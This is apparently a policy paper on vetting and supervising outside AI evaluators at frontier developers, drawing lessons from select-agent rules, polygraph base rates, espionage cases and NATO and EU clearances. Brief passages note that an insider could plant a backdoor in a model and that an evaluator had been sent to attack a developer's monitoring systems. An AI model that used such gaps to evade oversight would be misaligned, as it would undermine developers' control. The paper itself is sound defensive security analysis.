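The Federal Select Agent Program approves people for at most three years. In 2024 it had 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people. Refusals are clearly rare, perhaps because laboratories seldom put forward anyone they expect to fail. These figures don't give a refusal rate, because the active assessments include people approved in earlier years.

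The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the FBI's part as an electronic records check. Nobody interviews the applicant or her colleagues. A scientist with a clean record would pass despite a growing obsession. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a man with authorised access to the bacteria. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) divided the agents into tiers and set extra security requirements for Tier 1, the most dangerous.

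Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. The Department of Agriculture's version of the rules, *Security* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to have procedures for people to report their own problems and those of their colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* adds that staff should be trained to make both kinds of report. Laboratories must also limit who can enter outside working hours and put at least three barriers between the public and the agents.

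Unlike the Energy Department's rules, the government's guidance lets each laboratory choose how to monitor its staff. It suggests annual performance evaluations, an occupational health programme, periodic checks of criminal records and visa status, and regular reviews of whether people still need access. It also recommends that a committee help the responsible official make decisions about access. This approach is cheaper and less intrusive than a federal medical examination, but it depends on a laboratory's willingness to act against its own staff. A university may be reluctant to suspend a scientist who brings in large grants.

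The arrangements for visitors could transfer to AI almost unchanged. A researcher approved at one laboratory can ask the government to share that status with another for a limited period. If the home laboratory ends the researcher's access, it must tell the host immediately. Officials can also speed up an assessment for a short visit by a prominent researcher. Under a similar system, METR could have a staff member checked once, then send them to OpenAI in the summer and Anthropic in the autumn. If METR suspended that person, it would have to tell both companies immediately.

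### Proposals for AI, and what developers have adopted

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known early proposal, set out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. On personnel, it mainly advised reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes. The report appeared two years before METR first placed a researcher inside Anthropic, when a developer's own employees were the obvious insiders.

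The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after RAND's top security level, looks to the government to make up for the limits of private vetting. That help would mainly better inform the initial decision to admit someone. Colleagues would still have to notice changes in the person's behaviour after admission.

In the July 2026 agenda from Gekker and colleagues, experts rated hardware as more important than vetting. They ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing protects weights inside sealed parts of a chip while the model runs.

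This order of priorities resembles the Energy Department's rule that managers look for other controls before adding a job to the reliability programme. If nobody can extract the weights from a module, a developer has fewer people to watch. But such hardware mostly prevents copying. A researcher with permission to train the model could still plant a backdoor, because the module would run her instructions like any others.

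Developers have disclosed more about their technical controls than about how they monitor people. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that access to model weights now required authorisation from two people and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems. These controls, even combined with Anthropic's former intelligence officers and OpenAI's escorts for visitors, don't amount to a reliability programme, which would include regular reviews, a duty to report concerns and a way to regain access after a suspension.

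### Supervising a visiting researcher

Developers can't put someone who comes for six weeks through an annual cycle of medical and management reviews, but they can control what the visitor accesses and keep a record of it. Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls on security principles including least privilege (giving people only the permissions their task requires), limits on the duration of access, and "assume breach" (designing each control as if another had already failed).

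| Measure | What it involves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed device | The developer supplies a laptop, blocks outside storage and keeps the machine on site | Anything the visitor can remember or photograph |
| Least privilege | The visitor's account opens only the models and files that the agreed work requires | Misuse of those models and files |
| Activity logs | The system records which files the visitor opens and which commands they run | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
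| Two-person rule | A second authorised person must approve certain actions | Collusion, or a colleague who approves without looking |
| Escort | An employee stays with the visitor | Actions on screen that the escort doesn't understand |
| Expiry of access | The account closes on a set date unless someone renews it | Misuse before that date |
| Exit procedure | The developer collects badges and devices, closes accounts and reminds the visitor of continuing duties | Knowledge the visitor takes away |

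The two-person rule takes up a second person's time for every protected action. It makes sense for copying weights or changing a model that customers use, where one mistake could be irreversible or affect millions of people. If it applied to every prompt, reviewers would have to approve hundreds of requests a day and would soon stop checking them properly.

Escorts protect against less than they seem to. Select agent rules let cleaners and repair staff without approval work near the agents if an approved person accompanies them continuously. This is sensible for people who aren't under suspicion and have no reason to touch a culture. The Energy Department won't let a person under suspicion back into a material area even with an escort. An AI evaluator falls between these cases, since she isn't under suspicion but has to work directly with the sensitive material. An escort can stop her from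 wandering into another team's office, but would need to read code about as well as she does to notice that a script is copying more than it should.

Activity logs are more useful for that purpose if someone reads them during the visit. A developer could set its software to raise an alert when a visitor opens a file outside the agreed scope, works at unusual hours or tries to move a large amount of data. A person would need to follow up each alert, because evaluators do unusual things for good reasons. METR's researcher at Anthropic was there to attack the monitoring systems, so an honest week's work could have looked like an intrusion.

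After an evaluation ends, a visitor may still have access that the developer forgot to revoke, so collecting the visitor's badge is not enough. Under select agent rules, laboratories must audit all the select agents in long-term storage that a lead scientist controls whenever that scientist arrives or leaves. A developer could similarly account for every copy of a model that the visitor could reach, including versions the visitor had trained further. It should also review permissions during the visit, because evaluators' roles often change as they follow up what they find. Select agent rules require laboratories to change a person's access to sensitive files when their role changes.

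### What monitoring costs an evaluation

All these measures slow the work down. Evaluators usually can't list everything they will need in advance, because their next question depends on what they have just found. If each new request takes a day to approve, a researcher visiting for fifteen working days can follow a chain of about fifteen questions at most. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers provide any further information evaluators ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain the reason when they do refuse. They also suggest a dedicated contact at the company, and standard contracts so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch each time.

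Self-censorship is harder to see. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rushed may tell an evaluator so in private, but not in front of a colleague from the security team. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo may talk to have much the same effect. Evaluators who suspect that the company can read their drafts may also hold back, waiting to write down a hunch until they can prove it and then never following it up.

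The developer's control over evaluators' notes is the most direct threat to their independence. If evaluators work only on the developer's devices and can't take them off the premises, their notes, drafts and unfinished analyses stay with the developer. The developer could learn which weaknesses they had found and prepare a response before the report was written. It could also decide which notes they take home, and without notes an evaluator would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI read METR's or Redwood's notes, but outsiders can't confirm that it didn't.

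Charnock and colleagues propose protections for the final report. Evaluators would keep editorial control, the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. These protections would help a great deal with the published text but much less in the weeks before publication, when the developer could already have seen the evidence and the evaluators might have lost access to it.

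The security case for controlling notes is also weaker than the case for controlling weights. A developer has good reason to stop a terabyte of weights from leaving the building, and it can do so without reading an evaluator's notes. But notes can contain trade secrets, such as a training method, so some inspection before they leave seems fair. The conflict of interest arises when the team being assessed, or its managers, do the inspecting.

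A developer could have secrets removed from evaluators' material by a small security group that reports to a different part of the company from the team under assessment, or by an outside firm that both sides accept. The reviewers would remove agreed categories of secret, tell the evaluators what they had removed, and keep a sealed copy of the original in case of a dispute. They would be forbidden to pass anything to the team under assessment. The same group could hold the activity logs. Its staff would need an alert before opening the parts that show what an evaluator was investigating, and would record each time they opened them. The developer would still see large or unauthorised transfers as they happened.

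Suspension raises a similar conflict. A developer that can suspend any evaluator for security reasons can stop an investigation it finds awkward, and evaluators who know this may become more cautious. Yet the developer must be able to act within minutes if it sees model weights leaving its systems. The Energy Department's procedure is a reasonable compromise because it lets the supervisor act first and has someone else review the decision under a deadline. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that body could also review suspensions. Neither is fully outside the company, but the Energy Department's judges and under secretaries also work for the department.

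Evaluators' employers could do some of the monitoring. METR, for example, sees its staff all year and is much more likely than a developer to notice a change in someone's mood or finances. It could run its own suitability checks and train its staff to report concerns, as laboratories with Tier 1 agents do, and tell the developer only that a person's approval had ended. Its staff would then not have to discuss their debts or health with a company they might be about to criticise. However, an evaluator wants to keep its contract and its reputation, which could tempt it to deal with a problem quietly. Laboratories that handle select agents face the same temptation, but they must tell the government when they end someone's access, and why. AI evaluators have no agency to report to, so for now the developer would have to put that duty in the contract.

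## How many hostile insiders screening catches

Every check described so far, from a fingerprint search to an annual interview with a psychologist, has to distinguish a few hostile people from many loyal ones. How well it does this depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people in the group who are hostile. That share is presumably tiny among researchers who want to study AI models, so even a good test would flag mostly innocent people.

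### The polygraph calculation

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives the clearest account of the problem. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, all taking the test.

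The committee calculated results for two thresholds for how suspicious a chart must look before a person fails, one chosen to catch most of the spies and the other to avoid failing innocent people. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the committee's figures.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
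| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,200 |

At the sensitive setting, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. At the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but catches only two of the spies. The agency would classify about 99.9% correctly if it cleared everyone without testing.

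Passing a polygraph at the strict setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200. Yet the National Research Council committee found a widespread belief among officials that anyone who passes is "cleared". It also found signs that several agencies used lenient standards. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, of which 290, about 3%, produced a significant response or substantive information. The committee judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Russians, would probably have passed three such tests in 15 years of spying without trying to cheat.

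The calculation assumes that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is generous. The index is roughly the chance that the test rates a random liar as more suspicious than a random truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A National Research Council committee found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results. Most of these experiments asked volunteers about a mock crime. Security screening has to use vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, and the committee expected it to be less accurate.

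A polygraph can be useful to the police. If half the suspects in a case are guilty, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.80 and catches half the liars, about 81% of the people who fail it will be guilty. If the same test is given to a workforce with one spy in 1,000, about 0.4% of the people who fail it will be spies. The committee concluded that the base rate matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the setting, and that any screening method of similar accuracy has the same problem. The problem therefore applies to interviews and background checks at an AI developer.

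### One insider among 500

Suppose a research body has 500 staff, one of whom is hostile. Detection rates for background investigations are hard to find, so this example uses the rates for the polygraph's sensitive setting, which catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 16% of loyal ones.

On average, the check will flag 80 of the 499 loyal staff, and there is an 80% chance that it will also flag the insider. The body can therefore expect a list of about 81 people, each with a 1% chance of being the one it wants. The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, is:

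chance that a flagged person is hostile = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at 1 in 500, this is 0.0016 divided by 0.1613, or 1%.

The body could give everyone a second, independent check with the same error rates and act only on people who fail both. That would cut the list to about 13 people, each with roughly a 5% chance of being the insider. But the chance of missing the insider would rise from 20% to 36%, because passing either check would be enough to avoid action. If the body instead acted on anyone who failed either check, it would miss the insider only 4% of the time but would have to investigate about 148 people.

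Real checks are not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A false identity that gets past the records search will usually get past the references too, and a loyal but anxious researcher may do badly in both an interview and a polygraph. If two checks always made the same mistakes, the second would be useless, and the body would still have 81 names and a 20% chance of missing the insider. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious research on how well combinations work.

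Checks on definite facts have an advantage here because they raise few false alarms. Suppose a search for forged documents and undeclared employers misses four out of five hostile applicants but wrongly flags only one loyal person in 1,000. If there were one insider among 500 people, the search would flag nobody about half the time, but anyone it did flag would have about a 29% chance of being the insider, which easily justifies a closer look.

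The assumed base rate could also be wrong. One in 500 is double the rate in the committee's example, and the committee thought the true rate in the security agencies was far below 1%. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. AI companies may face a higher rate, since frontier weights are an attractive target and Anthropic has reported that people apply for jobs under false identities. But even if 10 of the 500 were hostile, the first check would flag about 86 people, and more than nine in ten of them would be innocent.

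Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by screening fewer people. If only 20 staff can copy the weights, a 16% false-alarm rate flags about three of them, and a security team can look into three cases properly. Each alarm is no more reliable, though, and a loyal member of the group still has a 16% chance of being falsely flagged.

When doctors screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, they usually have a more accurate one for the people who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Investigations can be slow. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. For a visiting evaluator with a four-month agreement, even a short investigation could amount to a refusal.

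### What is known about Americans who spied

PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, has collected public information on American spies for decades. Its first study, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), covered 117 people. The fourth in the series, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 and groups them by when they began. Most gave national defence secrets to a foreign government, but the 209 also include leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export law.

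| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Authorities intercepted them before they passed anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Only or main motive was money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Only or main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |

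Of the 209, 138 (66%) held a security clearance when they began, so the government had investigated and decided to trust them. Another 62 had none. Of these, according to Herbig, the largest group, 21 people, worked with an accomplice who had access, often a spouse or friend. Ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once seen legitimately, which no exit search could have prevented.

Half of the most recent group were at least 40 when they began, and many must have passed their first checks years earlier, while they were still loyal. Even a perfect check at entry would not have stopped Harold Nicholson, a career CIA officer who trained new recruits before he started selling secrets to Russia in 1994, and who blamed a costly divorce. It would have stopped Ana Montes. According to Herbig, a friend recruited her for Cuban intelligence while both were graduate students, and she then became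 the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years.

Spies' motives also make them hard to recognise. Adjudicators look for unexplained wealth, but in the recent group 34 of the 50 people whose payments are known received nothing. Some were caught before they were paid, and others spied out of conviction. Disgruntlement, a wish to please someone and a desire for recognition were common secondary motives, but many loyal employees have the same feelings.

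Vetting played a small part in the known detections. Surveillance and tips from other people account for roughly three-fifths of the methods that Herbig found in public sources, although the authorities often conceal how they caught someone. The Military.com security-awareness guide *Be Aware: How Spies Are Caught* attributes about half of the arrests of cleared Americans to defectors or sources inside the foreign intelligence service. Screening helped catch Nicholson, who failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, about 16 months after he began selling secrets. The FBI then watched him, examined his travel and finances, and arrested him 13 months after the test. Investigators treated the failed polygraph as a reason to look more closely, which is how the committee later recommended using the test.

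All of these studies can count only the spies who came to light, so the most skilful are the least likely to appear. An earlier government database of 148 cases, which Fischer describes in *Espionage by the Numbers*, was narrower still, since it included only people who had been convicted. Many of the young servicemen who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s failed quickly, so the records contain a lot of information about clumsy amateurs. Marta Velazquez, who recruited her friend Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, but the public didn't learn of her case until 2013.

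The selection effect may also make recent spies look less successful than they were. The share of spies with long careers fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening. But the figures leave out anyone who began spying in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015. Some of the decline may be real, and some may disappear as old cases surface.

The studies cannot measure how well clearances work because their data leave out two groups: people whom investigators turned away and who would have become spies, and the many cleared people who had debts, divorces or foreign relatives and never betrayed anything. Without the second group, researchers cannot tell how much more common, if at all, a given warning sign is among spies than among their colleagues. The database also excludes foreign nationals, so it offers little guidance on the staff of an international body.

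### The Ivins case

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at an American army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he alone had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 ill. He killed himself in 2008, shortly before prosecutors planned to charge him. According to CBS News, a federal judge then authorised a review of his mental health records, and a panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, completed it in 2011.

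The panel, as quoted by Lawfare, concluded that his "decades-long history of mental problems" should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Officials could have obtained the relevant information from his medical record if they had pursued it, according to Good Morning America. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he had left his illness off medical forms and that his employers hadn't followed up on his troubling behaviour. CBS News reported that the army gave him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not have to reinvestigate him periodically until 2009, after he had died.

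In Ivins's case a specific record existed and nobody read it, which is a different failure from the polygraph's ambiguous results for everybody. Better follow-up would have taken little effort. The strongest lesson for a developer or an evaluator's employer is that if a form mentions treatment, a previous dismissal or a gap in employment, someone should ask about it.

But Ivins is a single case, and the panel reviewed it knowing the outcome. It didn't have to find out how many other scientists with similar histories had handled pathogens for decades without harming anyone. If there were many, a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also have excluded them. The panel seems to have understood this problem. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

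His guilt also remains in dispute, since no court heard the case. A separate committee of scientists found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he sent the letters, according to Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011). If he was innocent, a stricter check would have removed a disturbed man but left the real attacker in place.

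### Deterrence, exclusion and legal duties

Much of the purpose of screening is deterrence, which detection rates don't measure. A foreign service that expects a careful investigation may not send its agent, and a person with something to hide may not apply. The National Research Council thought that polygraph programmes probably deter some people and prompt others to confess, but it based this on field reports and indirect evidence. It was struck by how little research existed on what makes screening a deterrent.

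The test's deterrent effect depends on what people believe about it. If everyone knew that nobody ever fails, it would deter very few people, so an agency has some reason to keep its standards vague. But managers who believe screening has removed the spies may relax other precautions, and good candidates may stay away for fear of a false accusation.

Herbig's cases show that determined people are hard to deter, though her data include only people whom deterrence failed to stop. In each of her three groups, about a quarter or more of those whose first step is known began by approaching a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassy entrances. Cuban intelligence trained Montes and Velazquez with practice polygraphs in 1985. A state that wants frontier weights badly enough may likewise train its recruits to pass screening.

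Screening is more clearly useful for excluding obvious risks. In 1985 a Washington stenography firm that handled Secret and Top Secret testimony employed Randy Jeffries as a messenger, although he had no clearance, had lost a job at the FBI and had gone through drug rehabilitation. The firm had lied to government auditors about its security. Within about two months he was offering the Soviets classified pages he had taken from a pile meant for destruction. An ordinary check, properly applied, would have kept him away from those papers. Refusals are rare in the select agent programme too, but each one may matter a great deal where one theft could be irreversible.

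A vetting form also creates duties that outlast the check. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. He gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair, and he altered her name on the form to make it look like a man's. The form didn't expose the affair, but someone who has to report a relationship can't later claim they didn't know it mattered, and a false answer gives an employer grounds to remove them without proving espionage.

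These benefits justify some screening of everyone who works near the weights, but not relying on it. The committee welcomed policies that make espionage harder, because they reduce the damage an undetected spy can do. The same reasoning supports ranking secure hardware above vetting, as the experts in Gekker and colleagues' agenda did.

### Errors that fall on people with foreign ties

The 16% false-alarm rate is an average, and some truthful people may be more likely than others to be falsely flagged. The National Research Council reported evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show bodily responses on a polygraph that resemble those of liars. The same may be true of truthful people whom the examiner already suspects. The committee was still uncertain whether the test works differently for different ethnic groups.

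There is even less evidence on clearances. None of the studies described here measures how often officials wrongly refuse people with foreign relatives, and this would be hard to do because officials rarely learn whether someone they refused would have been loyal. There are reasons to expect more errors with these applicants, though. A researcher with parents in Tehran has more contacts to declare, and American investigators can't easily check records there. Under the clearance guidelines, any remaining doubt counts against her, so missing information can lead to a refusal just as evidence of a risk would.

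The spy studies offer some support for paying attention to foreign ties, since naturalised citizens made up 23 of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, a far larger share than in the American population. But the other 44 were American by birth, and 36 of the 67 had no foreign relatives on record, so a lack of foreign ties is a poor sign that someone is safe. Having foreign ties is also a poor sign that someone is dangerous, because 23 people in a quarter of a century is a minute fraction of all naturalised citizens. If investigators look harder at one community, they will catch a larger share of its spies, which will appear to confirm that they were right to look there.

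Suppose that 100 of the 500 staff in the earlier example come from countries that the host government distrusts, and that the one insider is among them. Suppose too that the check wrongly flags 32% of the loyal people in this group, twice the rate for everyone else. It would flag about 32 loyal people from the group and at most one insider, so each person flagged would have only about a 2.5% chance of being the insider, even though the government was right about where the threat came from.

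A body could test its vetting for unfairness by recording the nationality and foreign ties of everyone it flags and comparing how the follow-up investigations end. A large gap between groups in unfounded alarms would be a reason to change the check. But with 500 staff and only a few dozen alarms a year, it could take years to distinguish bias from chance, so several developers and evaluators would have to pool their figures.

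## How international organisations clear staff of many nationalities

A research body with staff from fifty countries could not treat foreign ties as a warning sign, because every employee would be foreign to all but one of its member states. No single government would hold the records on all the staff.

International organisations have dealt with staff of many nationalities in two main ways. NATO, the Western military alliance, and the institutions of the European Union ask each person's own state to investigate and vouch for them, and the other states accept its word. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have members that would not accept one another's word about a possible spy. Both organisations therefore let each state refuse individual inspectors,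 and limit what the inspectors see.

### NATO relies on the home state

Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), each member state's national security authority, the body that grants clearances and vouches for them abroad, investigates NATO staff of its own nationality and decides whether to clear them. For NATO Confidential and NATO Secret, the investigation must cover at least the past five years and include a questionnaire, an identity check and a search of police and security records. For COSMIC Top Secret, the highest level, it must go back ten years, or seven if it includes interviews, and also cover finances, education, jobs and military service.

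The grounds for concern are similar to those in the American guidelines and include debts, drugs, dishonesty and relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could threaten. But national law limits what investigators may ask, so the depth of the check varies with the person's nationality. States are supposed to make up for any gaps, for example by requesting checks in countries where the person has lived.

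NATO then receives a form of about one page. It gives the person's name, date and place of birth and nationality, the government that granted the clearance, the level and the expiry date, and has a space for remarks. One security office normally sends the form to another, and people may carry their own only in exceptional circumstances. The state does not have to disclose on the form what the investigators found or how close the decision was.

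After that, the NATO office where the person works watches her conduct, encourages colleagues to take security seriously and reports any concern to her home state, which decides whether she keeps her clearance. If the state revokes it, it must tell the office immediately, and the office must exclude her from classified information. The office's reports matter a great deal because a clearance can last ten years, or seven at the highest level.

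A second nationality from outside NATO calls for special attention but isn't in itself a reason to refuse clearance, provided the home state sees no conflict of loyalty. People with no NATO nationality can also get access if they serve as full members of an allied state's army or civil service. The ally must be willing to share its own secrets of the same kind with the person's country, must have investigated the person as rigorously as it would a NATO national, and must be able to take legal action if the person mishandles information. Even then, they may not see nuclear information. Because the first condition depends on relations between governments, an excellent candidate fails if her government is on poor terms with the ally that employs her.

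The directive makes an exception for interpreters. If a task needs a native speaker and nobody with a clearance is available, the head of a NATO body can let an uncleared interpreter, even one from outside the alliance, work with specific documents up to COSMIC Top Secret. The justification must be in writing, and the interpreter can use only the computer systems needed for the task. NATO therefore already accepts that a rare skill can justify access without a clearance, as long as someone senior takes responsibility and the material is narrowly defined.

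The directive has no procedure for one ally to object to a person whom another ally has cleared, so all 32 depend on the weakest security office among them. For several years, the head of Estonia's office, Herman Simm, was a Russian agent. He was responsible for protecting NATO secrets there, and an Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009. No check on individual applicants could have protected the other allies from him, because he approved the checks.

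### One official's clearance at the European Commission

The EU's institutions use the same division of labour, and their rules are detailed enough to follow one person through. Suppose the European Commission hires a Finnish engineer in Brussels for a job that involves documents marked SECRET UE/EU SECRET, the second highest of the Union's four levels. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets out what happens:

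1. Her department identifies the job as one that needs access to classified information and tells the Commission Security Authority, which alone deals with the member states on clearances.
2. The Authority sends her the Finnish questionnaire. She must consent in writing to the investigation, and can't have the job if she refuses.
3. She returns the form to the Authority, which forwards it to Finland and adds anything relevant that it already knows about her.
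4. Finland investigates her under Finnish law.
5. Finland reports its overall assessment. If nothing adverse is known, the Authority may authorise her access for up to five years.
6. The Authority briefs her on the rules, and she acknowledges in writing that she understands them. She then sees only what her work requires.

The Council of the European Union (2013) sets the minimum content of the fourth step, in rules that closely resemble NATO's. The Council's rules treat second passports slightly more cautiously, giving a non-EU nationality as an example of something that could expose a person to pressure. Under these rules, if the engineer lives in Belgium, Finland must ask the Belgian authorities for help, and they must give it as far as their law allows. If she lives in Singapore, Finland must still ask, but EU rules can't oblige Singapore to answer.

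National experts on loan from a ministry have a much shorter wait because they bring a valid certificate from their home state. An authorisation stays valid when an official moves between EU institutions, and the new employer only has to notify the official's home state.

If Finland doesn't give a clean assessment, the Commission has to tell the engineer, and she can ask for a hearing. The Authority may then ask Finland for any further explanation that Finnish law allows it to give. If Finland confirms its finding, the Commission can't authorise her. The Commission can also refuse to authorise someone whose state has approved them.

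She can appeal against the investigation under Finnish law and against the Commission's decision under the EU's staff rules. The second appeal may not help her much, because the reasons for the decision are probably in a Finnish file that the Commission has never seen.

The rules set no deadline for Finland's first investigation. If the Commission needs the engineer urgently, it can consult Finland, make preliminary checks and grant her a temporary authorisation. The authorisation lasts six months at most, can't be repeated and doesn't cover the top level.

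When her five-year authorisation runs out, the Commission can extend it by up to twelve months, provided that Finland has reported nothing adverse within two months of receiving the renewal request. If Finland still hasn't answered when the extension ends, the Commission must move her to work that needs no clearance. A state can therefore end an official's career in sensitive posts by failing to reply. NATO is more lenient. If the home state confirms that a renewal is still under way, the NATO body can keep the person on at its own risk and review the decision every six months, with no final cut-off.

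Finland can also withdraw its assurance later. The Commission may again ask for an explanation, but if Finland confirms the adverse information, the Commission must remove the engineer from any post where she could see classified material or endanger security.

The Council checks whether the states deserve this trust. A committee of national security authorities discusses common problems, and the Council approves an annual programme of visits to see how member states protect its information. The Secretary-General also assesses each state's arrangements jointly with that state's own authority. For countries outside the Union, the Council concludes an agreement, sends assessors and then decides case by case what to release. These visits examine how well an office protects documents and would be much less likely to reveal that it had cleared the wrong person.

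### Klaus Fuchs and the missing warning

The best-known failure of home-state vouching predates both systems. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. The next year the German consul in Bristol told the British authorities about his politics, but MI5, the domestic security service, gave the report little weight because it came from Nazi officials. In 1941 Fuchs joined Britain's secret atomic bomb project. MI5 had some doubts but let him work because the project needed physicists. By the time he became a British subject in 1942, he was already passing secrets to Soviet intelligence.

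In late 1943 Britain sent a group of scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, to help build the American atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted a British assurance that the whole group had been through security checks and did not have them investigated again. MI5 files released decades later suggest that officials reconsidered Fuchs's case before he left, thought he would find it harder to meet communists in America, and preferred not to mention his politics to the Americans. Fuchs reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, in August 1944, and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950.

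The search for records had worked, because the warning was in MI5's files. British officials then misjudged how serious it was, at a time when they badly needed physicists. But Fuchs got into Los Alamos because the British government gave the Americans its conclusion without the warning behind it. The Americans couldn't weigh the risk themselves, even though most of the secrets now at stake were theirs.

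A complete file might not have kept Fuchs out. In the summer of 1943 Groves had overruled his own security officers to clear Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, whose communist associations they knew well. Groves might also have cleared Fuchs, who was a useful theoretical physicist. But he would have known to watch Fuchs, and might not have given him such wide access to the work.

NATO's confirmation form has the same gap. The directive expressly allows a state to accept a person's vulnerability to pressure if her loyalty is otherwise beyond doubt. The allies whose secrets she then reads see only the level and date of her clearance. The state could mention its reservations in the space for remarks, but it has little reason to advertise doubts about a person it has decided to send.

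### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is an example of how much allies can share when they trust one another's checks. It spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so their design is closely guarded. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop and use the technology together. The treaty commits all three to common rules on classified information. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the arrangement and decides unanimously.

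Under these rules, each government relies on the others to control the people under their authority, so the partners can work from the same drawings instead of only reading the same documents at meetings. Even a friendly government with an excellent security service doesn't automatically get this access. France is a close ally of all three countries and already has nuclear weapons. When it bought into the manufacture of the centrifuges under a further treaty in 2005, it got machines for its own plant on a "black box" basis, which means the French operator runs them without access to their designs.

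Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Leuven in Belgium, gained access to Urenco through a subcontractor. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities cleared him for limited work, apparently in part because his wife came from a Dutch family and he spoke of settling in the Netherlands.

Khan's clearance did not extend to the enrichment plant at Almelo, but he visited it within days of starting his job. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch, with little supervision. A colleague, Frits Veerman, later said he had seen centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and that his warnings had had no effect. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. In December he left for Pakistan, where he used what he had learned to build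 an enrichment programme.

Khan had passed a background check, but it covered only limited work, and the first failure was that nobody at Almelo enforced the limit. A tougher investigation in 1972 might have found very little, since Khan seems to have offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister only after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. There were later chances to stop him at the turnstile, at the translation desk and after the colleague's report, and a better check in 1972 would not have replaced them.

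The final lapse is more disputed. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the authorities had wanted to detain Khan, but the CIA had asked them to let him go so it could follow him. If so, the Dutch did eventually recognise the danger, but someone judged it more useful to watch Khan than to stop him.

The loss also shows how long a chain of reliance can become. The documents were German, and Germany relied on the Dutch government, which relied on a plant operator, which relied on a subcontractor. Each link added people whom Germany had never assessed. In the Fuchs case, a government gave its ally an incomplete account of a man, whereas in the Khan case, companies gave a man more access than the Dutch authorities had approved.

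### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and other buyers, and Iran's first generation of machines is based on the designs he took. Inspectors of these machines work for the IAEA, whose members include Iran, Israel, the United States, Russia and China.

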